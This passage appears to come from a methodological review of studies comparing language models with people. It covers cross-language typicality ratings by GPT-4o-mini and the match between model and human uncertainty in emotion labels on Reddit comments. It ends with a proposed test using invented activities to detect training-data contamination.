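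Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini directly how typical each item was, on a scale from 1 to 10. They had it play a 35-year-old from the country in question and averaged ten ratings. The average correlation with the human data over eight categories was 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The amount of training text doesn't explain this order well. By one estimate, 28 per cent of the training data for the related model GPT-4o was English and only 2.9 per cent was French, about the same as Spanish.

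Some of the differences between languages probably come from the human data. People did a different task from the model, listing as many examples of a category as they could, usually in 30 or 60 seconds. The examples that the most people listed counted as the most typical, so this measure of typicality depends partly on how easily a word comes to mind. The German data came from only 20 people, who had no time limit, and the Portuguese data came from children, some aged three. GPT-4o-mini answered as an adult, so its poor match with Portuguese children is weak evidence that it misunderstands Portuguese categories.

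The study compares one model's average with a group's average, so it can't show whether the model resembles any individual. It also provides little evidence about category boundaries, because nearly every item on the lists was one that people had named as a member. The five sets of norms appeared between 2008 and 2021, before GPT-4o-mini's release in 2024, so they may have been in the model's training data, which could have inflated the higher correlations.

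Inoshita and colleagues asked whether models are uncertain about the same cases as people. They used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with emotions from a list of 28 (including "neutral"). For each comment, they collected 40 replies from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, at four temperatures. They then compared the distribution of the model's labels with that of the people's labels, using a measure that is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The average ranged from 0.45 to 0.59. A small older model trained on the same kind of labels scored 0.30.

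The measure of uncertainty was *entropy*, which is 0 when every label is the same and rises as the labels spread out. The correlation between human and model entropy was between 0.20 and 0.24 for the four models, so the comments that divided people were only slightly more likely to get mixed labels from a model. Human entropy is a crude measure with so few people per comment. For example, it can take only three values if three people each choose one label. But the model trained on such labels reached a correlation of 0.47 on the same comments, so the crude measure doesn't fully explain the four models' low correlations.

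The results are less favourable to the models than the study's title, which suggests that models get the labels right and only the uncertainty wrong. Even for comments that everyone had labelled with the same emotion, the four models' average scores on the measure of difference were between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the trained model. Three of the four labelled too many comments with negative emotions such as disapproval and too few as neutral.

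Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model's distribution of labels closer to people's. For Qwen3-8B, the difference fell from 0.55 to 0.45. The weights didn't change, so two distributions can match more closely just because the answers are more random. The main Reddit dataset dates from 2020 and includes each person's labels, so the models may have seen it, but they don't seem to have gained much from it.

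None of the three studies asked both people and a model the same yes-or-no question about membership. The sports researcher can make this comparison with fairly little work, because Verheyen and Storms made their students' answers about 24 possible sports available online. She could give a model the same questionnaire in Dutch, compare its answers with each student's and see which group it fits better. Since the answers have been public for years, she should also ask new participants and the model about activities she has invented, such as the versions of stone-carrying. If the model agrees with people much more on the published list than on the new one, it may be repeating answers it saw in training. She would first have to check that people don't disagree with each other more about the new activities than about the old ones.
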